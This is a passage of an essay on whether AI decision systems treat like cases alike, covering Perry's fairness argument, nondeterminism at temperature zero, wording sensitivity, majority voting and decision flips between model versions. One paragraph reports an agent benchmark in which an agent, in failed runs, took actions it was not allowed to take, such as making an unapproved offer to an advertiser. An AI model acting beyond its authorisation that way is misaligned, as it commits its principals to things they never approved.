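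If E and L are equal, this reduces to F > 0, so any positive value for fairness is enough. Perry points out that he only needs readers to give the weak principle some chance of being true.

The argument works only if repeating a mistake carries no matching penalty. If repeating a wrong decision were unfair as well as wrong, the penalty would cancel the bonus. Perry rejects such a penalty. He argues that someone who gets the same undeserved favour as an earlier person has nothing to complain about, and he sees no general reason to take more care over repeating old errors than over making new ones. But his example is a generous error, and harsh errors are harder for his view. A claimant whom an agency wrongly refuses because it wrongly refused someone else does have a complaint. Perry can reply that the complaint is about the decision being wrong, which C already covers.

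Perry's comparison is also harder to apply to Hickey's case, because a deduction can take any value. If two equally good assessors choose 10 and 25 per cent, the best estimate may lie in between, perhaps at the midpoint of 17.5 per cent. The comparison leaves out intermediate values, so it fits yes-or-no decisions better, such as whether to accept a late appeal.

### Who has to prove what

A court can't see directly which of two officials is more likely to be right. Perry would have the court compare how able each official is to evaluate evidence, and what evidence each had. The court would compare their overall ability, so a more experienced official can match a cleverer one. Judges already do something similar when they choose between expert witnesses, and they decide whether two cases are alike whenever someone tries to distinguish a precedent.

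Perry also proposes shifting the burden of proof. The claimant must first show that an official decided a like case more favourably. The later official must then show that he or she is more likely to be right than the earlier one, and loses if there is no evidence either way. Perry justifies this by comparison with a coin toss, where people who haven't seen the result and have no reason to favour heads or tails give each a probability of one half. A court that knows nothing about the relative accuracy of two officials should likewise treat them as equally accurate, in which case the earlier decision prevails.

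Hickey could easily have met his part of the burden, but the assessor's office would have struggled to meet the rest. Both assessors had been distinguished barristers and had chaired the Bar of England and Wales, and they had the same information about the murder and the two men's records. Perry finds no evidence that Lord Brennan was the better judge of such cases, so under Perry's rule Hickey's deduction should have been 10 per cent.

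Perry is more tentative about turning this into law. He argues that officials left to themselves will sometimes depart from earlier decisions when they shouldn't, and that courts could stop them. That is a reason to make such departures unlawful, but he does not claim it outweighs every reason against.

### Is equality worth anything by itself?

The legal scholar Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle of treating like cases alike has no content. He reasoned that applying the principle requires a standard for which people count as alike, and that anyone who has this standard can apply it directly without appealing to equality. Foran, in *The Cornerstone of Our Law*, attributes a similar view to the philosopher Joseph Raz and illustrates it with planning permission. If the rule is to refuse permission for work on listed buildings, the rule already requires that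 two owners of listed buildings both be refused, and adding that the owners are equals changes nothing.

The criticism is correct about similarity. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* points out that any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others, so an agency must decide which facts matter before it can look for similar cases. A program that retrieves past cases because they use similar words may find cases with no legally relevant similarities.

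But Westen's argument works best where the rule determines the answer, and Nevada's "good cause" rule may not determine one for Ortiz. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of someone who innocently buys stolen goods. The buyer and the original owner both have a good claim, and legal systems differ on who keeps the goods. Either answer may be acceptable, but once a court has chosen one, equality is a reason to choose it again for the next buyer. Perry's inequality gives the same result, because if both answers are correct, E and L are both 1 and the decision depends on fairness.

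The other common criticism is that equality can require making people worse off. An agency that had wrongly refused Webb could treat Ortiz equally by wrongly refusing her too. Philosophers call this levelling down, and the objection is associated with Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991). A defender of equality might answer that levelling down is always worse overall, so nobody ever needs to do it. Parfit (2012) rejected this answer because he thought a moral theory can be implausible for what it counts as a reason, even if other reasons always outweigh it. Perry makes the same objection to the moderate fairness principle.

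The weak principle avoids the objection because it gives no weight to treating people equally badly. An official who follows it under uncertainty will still repeat some wrong refusals without knowing which ones are wrong. Departing from earlier decisions would also produce wrong decisions, and just as many if the two officials are equally accurate.

Foran defends consistency differently, as a presumption based on the equal respect that everyone is owed under the law. He agrees with critics who reject a strict rule of identical treatment, but says that nobody seriously proposes one. Other legal principles determine whether a reason for departing from an earlier decision, such as a mistake in it, is good enough. Foran therefore thinks English courts can deal with inconsistency by asking whether a decision was reasonable, and he opposes a separate legal duty of the kind Perry favours.

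The two accounts also differ on how a series of similar decisions adds weight. Foran holds that the presumption grows stronger as an authority treats more people the same way. On Perry's account, further decisions add weight if they are further evidence that the answer is correct. If twenty human referees independently accept appeals like Webb's, that is good evidence that accepting them is right. Twenty acceptances by the same model version are much weaker evidence, since the version may have made the same error each time. Even so, twenty people have had their appeals heard, and on Foran's view Ortiz can point to all of them.

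### Reliance and predictability

People also plan around what officials have done before. If an agency has always accepted appeals from people waiting for a promised call, a legal adviser may tell a client that it is safe to wait. Changing the practice would then hurt someone who had acted sensibly, even if the old practice was wrong.

This argument can easily become circular, because a past decision doesn't by itself entitle anyone to expect the same again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a company that buys stationery from a supplier in January. The supplier may hope for another order but has no right to one. The expectation becomes legitimate if the institution has a practice of following its decisions, or some independent reason to follow them. But an institution can announce that it is ending such a practice, so reliance can't be the only reason for having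 one.

Predictability is a separate reason to follow earlier decisions. Officials make mistakes and disagree, so someone who reads only the statute may be unable to tell how a case will go. If officials follow earlier decisions, a lawyer who knows those decisions can make an informed guess, and people can comply with the law more easily. Unlike the weak fairness principle, predictability sometimes supports following a decision that really was wrong, because people can still plan around a settled wrong answer. An agency has to weigh that benefit against the harm the wrong answer does.

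Both reasons depend on people being able to find out about the earlier decisions. Even if an AI agent followed a private case base perfectly, that wouldn't help claimants predict its decisions. Fairness doesn't depend on publicity. Ortiz has the same claim to be treated as Webb was even if she has never heard of him, although she has to find out about him to make it.

### Replacing officials with model versions

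Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, noted that machine-learning models might seem to have no problem with consistency. The models he had in mind generally give the same output for the same input until a new version replaces them. Language models that sample their answers can vary even within a single version. Perry writes about officials and judges, so applying his argument to either kind of variation extends it, and he may not agree with the results.

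The extension is simplest when one model version has handled both cases. Suppose that it accepted Webb's appeal and, because of sampling, would now refuse Ortiz's. Both outputs come from the same weights, instructions and settings, so each is equally likely to be correct unless there is some other reason to trust one more. Two runs of one model version are as equal as decision-makers can be, whereas human assessors are only roughly equal. Perry's argument then supports following the earlier answer, and doing so does not reduce expected accuracy. The two answers would no longer be equally reliable if the agency ran Ortiz's file a hundred times and took the most common answer, provided tests showed that this was more accurate than a single run.

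A new model version is usually supposed to be better than the old one. Suppose that the older version decides 90 per cent of cases correctly and the newer one 92 per cent, that each case has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that the versions make their errors independently. Only the newer version is right in 9.2 per cent of cases (0.92 × 0.10), and only the older one in 7.2 per cent (0.90 × 0.08). They therefore disagree in 16.4 per cent of cases, and the newer version is right in about 56 per cent of those disagreements (9.2 / 16.4).

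So although the newer version is right 92 per cent of the time overall, it does only a little better than a coin toss when the two disagree. Putting these figures into Perry's inequality, with the common divisor 0.164 left out, the agency should keep the older answer if

0.072 × (C + F) > 0.092 × C

0.072 × F > 0.020 × C

F > 0.28 × C (approximately).

The older answer should stand if the fairness bonus is worth more than about 28 per cent of the value of a correct decision. Suppose the older version has already decided a like case for each of 1,000 new cases, and the two versions disagree about 164 of the new ones. The agency gets 92 of those right if it always sides with the newer version and 72 if it always sides with the older one. Those 72 claimants also receive the same correct treatment as the people before them. The agency has to decide whether that equal treatment is worth 20 more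 wrong decisions.

This weighing differs from the exception in *Consistency in Administrative Law*, which ends the duty to follow an earlier decision as soon as the later official is more likely to be correct. A newer version that was only two percentage points more likely to be correct could then always depart. By the inequality in *Precedent and Fairness*, the newer version may still have to follow the earlier decision. Perry gives the example of a court that has a 0.6 chance of being right when the earlier court had a 0.4 chance. The later court should still follow the earlier decision if fairness is worth more than half as much as correctness. Perry says he doesn't know how to measure fairness against correctness, but he finds it plausible that fairness is not vastly less important.

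The case for the older answer weakens quickly as the newer version improves. The table still assumes that the older version is 90 per cent accurate and that the two versions' errors are independent.

| Accuracy of newer version | Disagreements in which the newer version is right | Fairness bonus needed to keep the older answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | anything above zero |
| 92% | 56% | 28% of a correct decision |
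| 95% | 68% | 111% of a correct decision |
| 99% | 92% | 1,000% of a correct decision |

Few people would value consistency ten times as much as getting the decision right. If accuracy improves greatly, fairness is no longer a plausible reason to keep the older answer.

The assumption of independent errors also favours the older version. Two versions from one developer may well fail on many of the same cases. Suppose that both are wrong in 5 per cent of cases, instead of the 0.8 per cent that independence implies. The newer version is then right alone in 5 per cent of cases and the older one in 3 per cent, so the newer version is right in 62.5 per cent of disagreements and the required bonus rises to 67 per cent. In the extreme case, the newer version corrects some old errors and adds none, so it is right whenever the two disagree, and no fairness bonus could justify keeping the older answer.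 With accuracies of 90 and 92 per cent, the required bonus cannot fall below 25 per cent, so the figure of 28 is close to the minimum.

Predictability favours keeping the older answer whether or not that answer was right, so its value doesn't depend on E. In the example with independent errors, even if fairness counted for nothing, the older answer should stand if predictability is worth more than about 12 per cent of the value of a correct decision.

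### Accuracy on which cases?

An agency choosing between Webb's outcome and a new one for Ortiz needs to know how accurate the two versions are on late appeals. Perry defines equal decision-makers as those who are equally likely to be right on a particular matter, and a version that is more accurate on average can be much less accurate on some matters. Suppose late appeals make up 5 per cent of an agency's cases. The older version gets 90 per cent of every kind of case right. The newer one gets 80 per cent of late appeals and 92.6 per cent of everything else right, an average of 92 per cent. When the two disagree about a late appeal, the older version is right about 69 per cent of the time. The agency should then keep the older version's answer even if it gives no weight to fairness.

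Both versions will probably be less accurate than usual on close calls. If the older one is right 60 per cent of the time and the newer one 62 per cent, with independent errors, the newer version is right in only 52 per cent of the cases where they disagree, and a bonus of 9 per cent is enough to keep the older answer. The same two-point lead therefore justifies fewer departures in the cases where the written rule gives the least guidance. Accuracy is also harder to define in those cases. Nevada's contract counts a decision as correct if state workers judge it correct, and they may disagree on a close call.

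The agency has a much stronger reason to depart from an earlier decision when it knows of a specific mistake in it than when the newer version scores slightly better on average. If the older version overlooked a document in Webb's file or applied the wrong statute, the newer one had better evidence or a better grasp of the law in that case. Perry's exception would cover either mistake.

Perry's burden of proof would require the agency to produce evidence of this kind before refusing Ortiz. In one respect that is easier with models than with people, because an agency can run both model versions on the same past cases if it still has access to the older one. Perry had to compare the careers of Sir David Calcutt and Lord Brennan because nobody could ask them both to assess the same several thousand files. But small improvements take a lot of testing to establish. If the two versions' errors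 are independent, an agency would need about 3,200 files to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between 90 and 92 per cent accuracy at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It may have far fewer late appeals with answers it trusts, and almost none from people who were waiting for a promised call. If it can't show that the newer version is better at such cases, Perry's rule would give Ortiz the same answer as Webb.

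## How often does one AI system decide the same case differently?

Perry's argument would have little practical importance if AI systems already treated like cases alike. Whether they do depends mostly on the case. When the rule gives a clear answer, the best current models rarely depart from it on a second run. In close cases, they often reach a different decision the second time, and they can also respond to legally irrelevant differences in wording. These inconsistencies occur even when the agency keeps the same model version, and replacing the model brings further changes.

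### Why identical files can get different decisions

The simplest cause is sampling, which can make two runs on Ortiz's file diverge at any token. The output may then discuss the agency's failure to call her back in one run and focus on the eight days in another.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice, but the output can still vary because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does billions of additions for each token, and their order can slightly change the probabilities.

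The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained in September 2025. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its software splits up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. Ortiz's file might share a batch with three other requests on a Sunday night and with two hundred on Monday morning. A server that receives exactly the same batch twice produces exactly the same output, so the variation isn't caused by the chip's many processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which engineers had often blamed. But users can't control which other requests are in their batch.

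The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so the two continuations were probably close in probability, and a rounding difference was enough to change which one ranked higher.

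The lab fixed this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some optimisation. By late 2026 most of that slowdown had gone. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, achieved batch invariance while adding only 4 to 17 per cent to the time per token. The built-in deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. Xin and colleagues also found that, without a fix, changing only the load on the server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5 per cent.

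An agency can use this fix only if it or its supplier controls the serving software. The choice of software can also affect a model's answers. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that one small model, with identical weights, solved 78.6 per cent of a set of maths problems under one serving program and 74.1 per cent under another. For a second model, the difference was only 0.2 percentage points.

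### Repeated runs on legal questions

Legal disputes, unlike school maths problems, often have no single right answer. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 US federal appeals on which the judges had split two to one. They had a model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then asked three other models which party should win, 20 times per question, at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. Newer models have replaced all three.

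Those percentages overstate how often two runs disagree. If a model picks the same party in 95 per cent of its runs, a set of 20 runs will include at least one different result 64 per cent of the time, but two runs chosen at random will differ only 9.5 per cent of the time.

A legal expert also read pairs of contradictory answers from one model to the same question and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight they gave each argument. An agency that relies on a reviewer to check each draft could therefore miss the contradiction, because a reviewer who saw only one answer would probably find nothing to correct.

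Some newer models are much steadier. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three of them mark the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam three times at temperature zero. They measured how well each model's marks agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro, whose marks for the same answer typically varied by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. The sample is small, and a difference of that size is less serious than a different winner.

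Other results vary with the model and the task. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested models' judgments of persuasive arguments. GPT-5.5 gave the same judgment in all three runs 89.8 per cent of the time, and MiniMax-M2.5 did so 58.5 per cent of the time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash answered questions about contracts repeatedly, and its answers differed in 6 of 90 comparisons under one set of conditions and 9 of 90 under another.

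The variation occurs mostly in close cases. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, asked GPT-4.1 at temperature zero which of two answers was better for each of 500 coding or maths prompts. Repeating the same test changed the result (a win, a loss or a tie) on 21.2 per cent of the prompts. The result changed on 43.4 per cent of the prompts that the model had called a tie in a separate run, but on only about 5 per cent of those where it had clearly preferred one answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text. Over five passes, every verdict that changed had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

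An agency could easily overlook this inconsistency. In Yorke's test, the overall score moved by only about one point between runs because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. A benefits office's system might accept 60 per cent of late appeals every month, yet accept a different 60 per cent if the office ran the same appeals again.

Asking for reasons may add to the variation. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to give its verdict alone, reruns changed 2 to 7 per cent of the results, compared with 18 to 21 per cent when it reasoned first. The reasoning may not be the only cause, because the shorter instructions differed in other ways and the model called many more ties with them. An agency that must give reasons can't leave them out to reduce the variation.

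### Longer cases leave more room to diverge

An AI agent that reads a file, looks up rules and drafts a decision can vary between runs at every step, including the reading. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice, with identical settings and at temperature zero. Both runs listed the same issues for 30 judgments. In the other 20, at least one issue appeared in only one run. If an agent overlooks Ortiz's phone call when it reads her file, it has no reason to look up whether waiting for a promised call counts as good cause.

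The newest models have this problem too. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests AI agents on everyday tasks in an organisation. The best agent, Astra 6.2 max, solved 84.0 per cent of the tasks at least once in three runs but only 50.0 per cent in all three. It solved 32 tasks in some runs but not in others. On half of those, the agent did something in a failed run that it was not supposed to do, such as making an advertiser an offer nobody had approved.

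*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports a test in which an AI system reviewed each patient's records ten times. An automated scorer rated the reviews, and the scores were highly consistent for only 27 of 190 patients. The scorer varied about a fifth as much as the system, so it can't account for most of the variation in scores.

Many differences between runs are harmless. Two runs may open the documents in a different order, word their reasons differently and both accept the appeal. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that variation matters only when it affects the official outcome. They would let a model's work vary, then apply a fixed check before any result becomes official. This check would stop a system from allowing 14 days where the statute gives 11. It would not protect Ortiz,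 because accepting and refusing her appeal may both be lawful. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that runs can produce different results that all pass the check.

### The same facts in different words

Rerunning a file shows how much one claimant's result depends on chance. But Ortiz and Webb would never submit identical files. One might write "I was told someone would ring me back" and the other "They said they'd call". Even legally alike cases are worded differently, so batch invariance can't guarantee them the same decision.

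Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, measured how wording affected AI decisions on US consumers' complaints about banks and other financial firms. Two models, told to keep every fact, rewrote each of 1,000 complaints in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social status. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy such as correcting the customer's records, and money. GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about whether to award money for two styles of the same complaint 3.8 per cent of the time, GPT-5-mini 6.3 per cent and Jev 2.6 to 3.3 per cent.

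These rates are low partly because the systems seldom awarded money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it for 8.6 per cent of the rewritten complaints. If one version of a complaint won money from GPT-4o-mini, another version picked at random would have won none about 22 per cent of the time (0.038 / (2 × 0.086)). For GPT-5-mini, which awarded money for 11.4 per cent, the figure is about 28 per cent.

Priest checked several other explanations. The rewriting models might have changed the facts, so two further models compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. One found a material change in 3.3 per cent of them and the other in 11.7 per cent. Leaving out the suspect versions reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate of disagreement in that sample only slightly, from 5.0 to 4.7 per cent. The systems also responded to differences in the facts. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often when a complaint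 included a documented bank error and a loss than when it described the customer's own mistake.

Some of the disagreement presumably comes from run-to-run variation rather than wording. When GPT-4o-mini decided identical texts again, it chose the same remedy 97.2 per cent of the time. The remaining 2.8 per cent covers all three remedies, so it can't be subtracted from the 3.8 per cent for money alone.

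Complaints whose style suggested an older, more educated or better-off writer got slightly more generous remedies. The gaps between groups were all within half a percentage point, much smaller than the variation in individual complainants' outcomes. A test that compared only group averages would have missed most of this variation.

The study is a limited guide to benefit decisions. Models generated the writing styles, and real claimants' writing may have a larger or smaller effect. The instructions to each system included the fact that banks pay money for only about 3 per cent of complaints, which probably discouraged awards. Two of the systems are small or dated models. Late appeals that depend on "good cause" may also include more borderline cases than bank complaints do, in which case wording would matter more.

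Priest tried rewriting every file in one plain style before the system decided it. This nearly eliminated GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and social status, but it did not detectably make individual decisions more stable, perhaps because the standard version is just another rewording.

Making a system more repeatable can make wording matter more. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) distinguishes stability across repeated calls from stability across reworded prompts, and finds that a model can gain one while losing the other. Suppose the probability of "accept" is 0.55 with Webb's wording and 0.45 with Ortiz's. With sampling at a temperature of 1, they get different decisions 50.5 per cent of the time. At temperature zero, if each decision comes down to a single token, Webb is always accepted and Ortiz is always rejected. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 instead, their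 decisions would differ 26 per cent of the time at temperature 1 but never at temperature zero, because both would always be accepted.

### Taking a majority vote

Another remedy is to run each file several times and go with the majority. Suppose a model accepts a certain kind of late appeal in 70 per cent of runs, whoever the claimant is. If Webb and Ortiz both file such an appeal and each file is run once, the chance that the model accepts Webb's and refuses Ortiz's is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 per cent. The reverse is equally likely, so they get different answers 42 per cent of the time.

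With five runs per file, the agency accepts an appeal if three, four or five of them do. The probability of that is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837.

The probability that two identical claimants get different answers has clearly fallen, but it is still about 27 per cent (2 × 0.837 × 0.163).

| Chance of acceptance in one run | Different answers, one run each | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 25 runs |
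|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| 70% | 42.0% | 27.3% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |

Voting across repeated runs helps least when a model is almost evenly split between two decisions. If one decision is clearly more common, a few runs are enough to show it, but if the model reaches it only 55 per cent of the time, even 25 runs barely help. The Airbnb refund that DeepSeek's model approved in three of six runs may have been such a case.

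The table assumes that both claimants have the same chance in each run, but differences in how their files are worded can make those chances unequal. If Webb's file has a 55 per cent chance and Ortiz's has 45 per cent, taking the majority answer from 25 runs for each claimant gives them different results 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50.5 per cent for one run each. This is because adding runs makes each claimant's result depend more on the wording of her own file.

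Priest instead rewrote each complaint in three standard styles and took the majority decision. GPT-4o-mini's rate of disagreement about money fell from 4.1 to 3.6 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Repeatable decisions can still be arbitrary

With batch invariance and a temperature of zero, an agency can get the same decision from the same file every time. It could also keep sampling and fix the seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. But a repeatable decision can still be arbitrary. A program that accepted late appeals only from people with even file numbers would be repeatable too. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recount that the Virginia Supreme Court removed a judge, James Shull, for settling a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. Recording the result and repeating it whenever someone reopened the file would hardly have made his decision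 less arbitrary.

A repeatable answer can also be wrong every time. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models had to pick out the genes that met a statistical threshold. Their answers were nearly identical from run to run, yet some had no gene in common with the correct list. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, Claude 3.5 was the most consistent of the three main models but agreed with the court's decision only 53 per cent of the time. The judges had split on those cases, so disagreeing with the court was not necessarily an error, but the model's consistency was no evidence that it was right.

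The marking rules for the Thai bar exam don't specify how to mark an answer that reaches the right conclusion but leaves out the decisive section of the code. On three such answers, two human examiners gave marks between 6 and 8, and the third gave 1 or 2. Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings of the rules legitimate. Of 26 AI models, 22 gave marks in or near the 6-to-8 range, and none consistently matched the strict examiner.

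When human examiners disagree like this, someone may notice the gap in the rule and fill it. If one model marks every paper, nobody sees the gap, and the model's reading in effect becomes the rule without anyone choosing it. That reading was generous in the Thai exam but could as easily have been harsh. Priest cites an argument by the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that arbitrariness at scale matters morally in its own right. A claimant refused by one strict official might do better with another, but has no such chance when one system handles every case.

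Ortiz therefore needs a reason that is based on facts the rule treats as relevant and is consistent with accepting Webb. An assurance that the system would refuse her again tomorrow is not enough.

### Are human officials more consistent?

Human officials are often less consistent than these models, as the different deductions for Robinson and Hickey suggest. The best-known figures come from *Refugee Roulette* (2007), in which the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared American asylum decisions by judges in the same immigration court. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5 per cent chance of asylum before one judge and 88 per cent before another. If the two judges received similar cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83 per cent of them.

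Those two judges were extremes. The economists Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) studied US federal disability insurance, where examiners differ in how often they approve applications. They estimated that a stricter or more lenient examiner could have changed the outcome for about 23 per cent of applicants. Both studies use data from before 2010, so current rates may differ.

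In a more recent experiment, described in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a test that 61 US federal judges had taken. A driver had injured his friend in a car accident, and the question was whether to apply the law of Kansas, which caps damages, or that of Nebraska, which does not. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which in the experiment meant the state where both people lived. The case file came in eight versions that varied the court, the place of the accident and which person was more sympathetic.

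The judges reached the legally correct result 52 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 reached it every time. If the judges' rate was the same in every version, two judges with identical files would have disagreed about half the time. Posner and Saran caution that a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using the discretion that a standard like South Dakota's allows, or trying to do justice between the parties. Their test also had an answer that they considered correct, so GPT-5's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle close cases.

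In the Thai study, agreement (alpha) was 0.36 among the three human examiners and 0.77 among the three main models. Without the three answers that the marking rules don't cover, the figures were 0.73 and 0.79. Almost all of the models' advantage in consistency therefore came from those three answers, where a single interpretation is hardest to justify.

These comparisons are imperfect because they usually set differences between people against differences between runs of one model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), for example, compares a model's 86 per cent agreement with itself to 81 per cent agreement between different people on another set of questions. It would be fairer to compare the model with one official who decides the same case twice, but officials tend to remember their cases. Asylum judges also hear different applicants, so differences between their cases may explain part of a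 gap in their grant rates. Similar grant rates don't prove agreement either, since two judges who each accept half of all applicants could be accepting opposite halves.

When an agency replaces thirty referees with one system, decisions no longer vary between referees but instead vary between runs and wordings. The total variation may well be smaller. It is also much easier to measure, because having a second referee decide every late appeal would double the work, while running the model a second time adds little. An agency that never does this won't know which of its decisions could have gone the other way.

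## How many decisions change when the model is replaced?

Suppose the agency switches to a newer model version in the month between Webb's appeal and Ortiz's. The supplier advertises the new version as slightly more accurate, and the agency confirms this in its own tests. Ortiz can infer very little from this about her chance of getting the same answer as Webb, because two versions with almost the same accuracy can disagree about a handful of cases or a large share of them.

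### Counting flips

A flip is a case whose decision changes when the agency decides it again, here with the new version in place of the old one. The flip rate is

flip rate = cases the two versions decide differently / all cases.

A negative flip goes from a correct decision to a wrong one:

negative flip rate = cases the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong / all cases.

Some researchers calculate the negative flip rate as a share of the cases the old version got right, rather than all cases, which gives a higher figure. If the old version is right in 9,000 of 10,000 cases and the new one gets 720 of those wrong, the rate is 7.2 per cent of all cases but 8 per cent of those the old version got right.

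When the only possible decisions are yes and no, every flip either spoils a correct decision or corrects a wrong one. The number of flips is the sum of the two, but the gain in accuracy is only the difference between them. If the versions that are 90 and 92 per cent accurate decide the same 10,000 cases, the new version must correct 200 more decisions than it spoils, but it could spoil anywhere from none to 800.

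| How the errors overlap | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Total flips | Both versions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version errs only where the old one did | 0 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Errors are independent | 720 | 920 | 1,640 | 80 |
| No errors in common | 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 0 |

The flip rate distinguishes these rows, which an accuracy score can't do, and the agency can calculate it without knowing any correct answers. That makes it especially useful for close calls, where a "negative" flip is hard to define. Because the flip rate includes some run-to-run variation, the agency also has to check how often the old version decides the same case differently when run again.

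### What happened in recent updates

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares old and new versions of small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. It covers five ordinary updates and the much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3. All models were tested at temperature zero on multiple-choice questions, maths and programming.

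On 3,000 hard multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 gave wrong answers to 277 of the 951 that Llama 3 had answered correctly. Its overall score fell by only 0.6 percentage points because it correctly answered nearly as many questions that Llama 3 had got wrong. In one Mistral update, accuracy on difficult maths problems rose by 1.8 points, but the new version failed on 55 per cent of the problems that the old one had solved.

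Flips were rarer where the old version was already good. On school maths problems, Qwen2.5 got about 91 per cent right and Qwen3 about 94 per cent. Qwen3 got 31 problems wrong that Qwen2.5 had got right, compared with about 74 if their errors had been independent. If errors overlapped to the same degree in the example above, the new version would get about 300 previously correct decisions wrong instead of 720, and about 800 decisions would change in total. Assuming independence probably overstates the number of changes for a capable model on clear cases, but 800 is still four times the net gain in correct decisions.

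The other large comparison also used commercial models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions from six model families grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the instructions the same and compared the grades with those of human assessors. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, 28.0 per cent of the grades went from right to wrong, compared with 2.3 per cent when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash.

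The paper describes these figures as shares of the correct grades, but they must be shares of all grades. GPT-4o Mini was right about 58 per cent of the time, so losing 28 per cent of its correct grades would have lowered accuracy by at most 16 points, and accuracy fell by 21. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong nearly half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right. The table puts both studies on the same basis. The accuracies for relevance are averages of two test sets, and the last column is calculated from the others.

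| Update | Task | Accuracy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Multiple choice | 31.7% to 31.1% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Multiple choice | 41.5% to 43.6% | 12.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Relevance | 58.0% to 37.2% | 28.0% | about 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | Relevance | 52.8% to 58.0% | 5.7% | about 11% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | Relevance | 48.3% to 48.9% | 2.3% | about 3% |

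Some of the smaller figures may be run-to-run variation. When Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times, overall accuracy hardly changed, but individual results may still have differed between runs, as they did in Yorke's test.

The instructions made a big difference. Yu and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, in which the model rates how well the passage answers each of several set questions and then derives a grade from the ratings. With this method, GPT-5 Mini was more accurate than GPT-4o Mini, and only 11.5 per cent of grades went from right to wrong. But in most other updates, more grades went from right to wrong with the elaborate method than with the simple one. In the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the share was 4.8 per cent with the simple method and 11.5 per cent with the elaborate one. An agency that splits "good cause" into separate questions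 about delay, excuse and harm can't assume that this will make updates safer.

To find out why the newer Gemini Flash versions went wrong, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new reasoning, and checked 50 of its diagnoses by hand. With the simple instructions, the most common fault was focusing on one detail and neglecting the passage as a whole (31 per cent). With the elaborate instructions, it was applying too strict a standard (33 per cent), and in another 18 per cent the reasoning was sound but the grade contradicted it. If the grade contradicted the reasoning in Ortiz's case, a referee who read only the reasons might think her appeal had succeeded.

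### Can an agency predict which decisions will flip?

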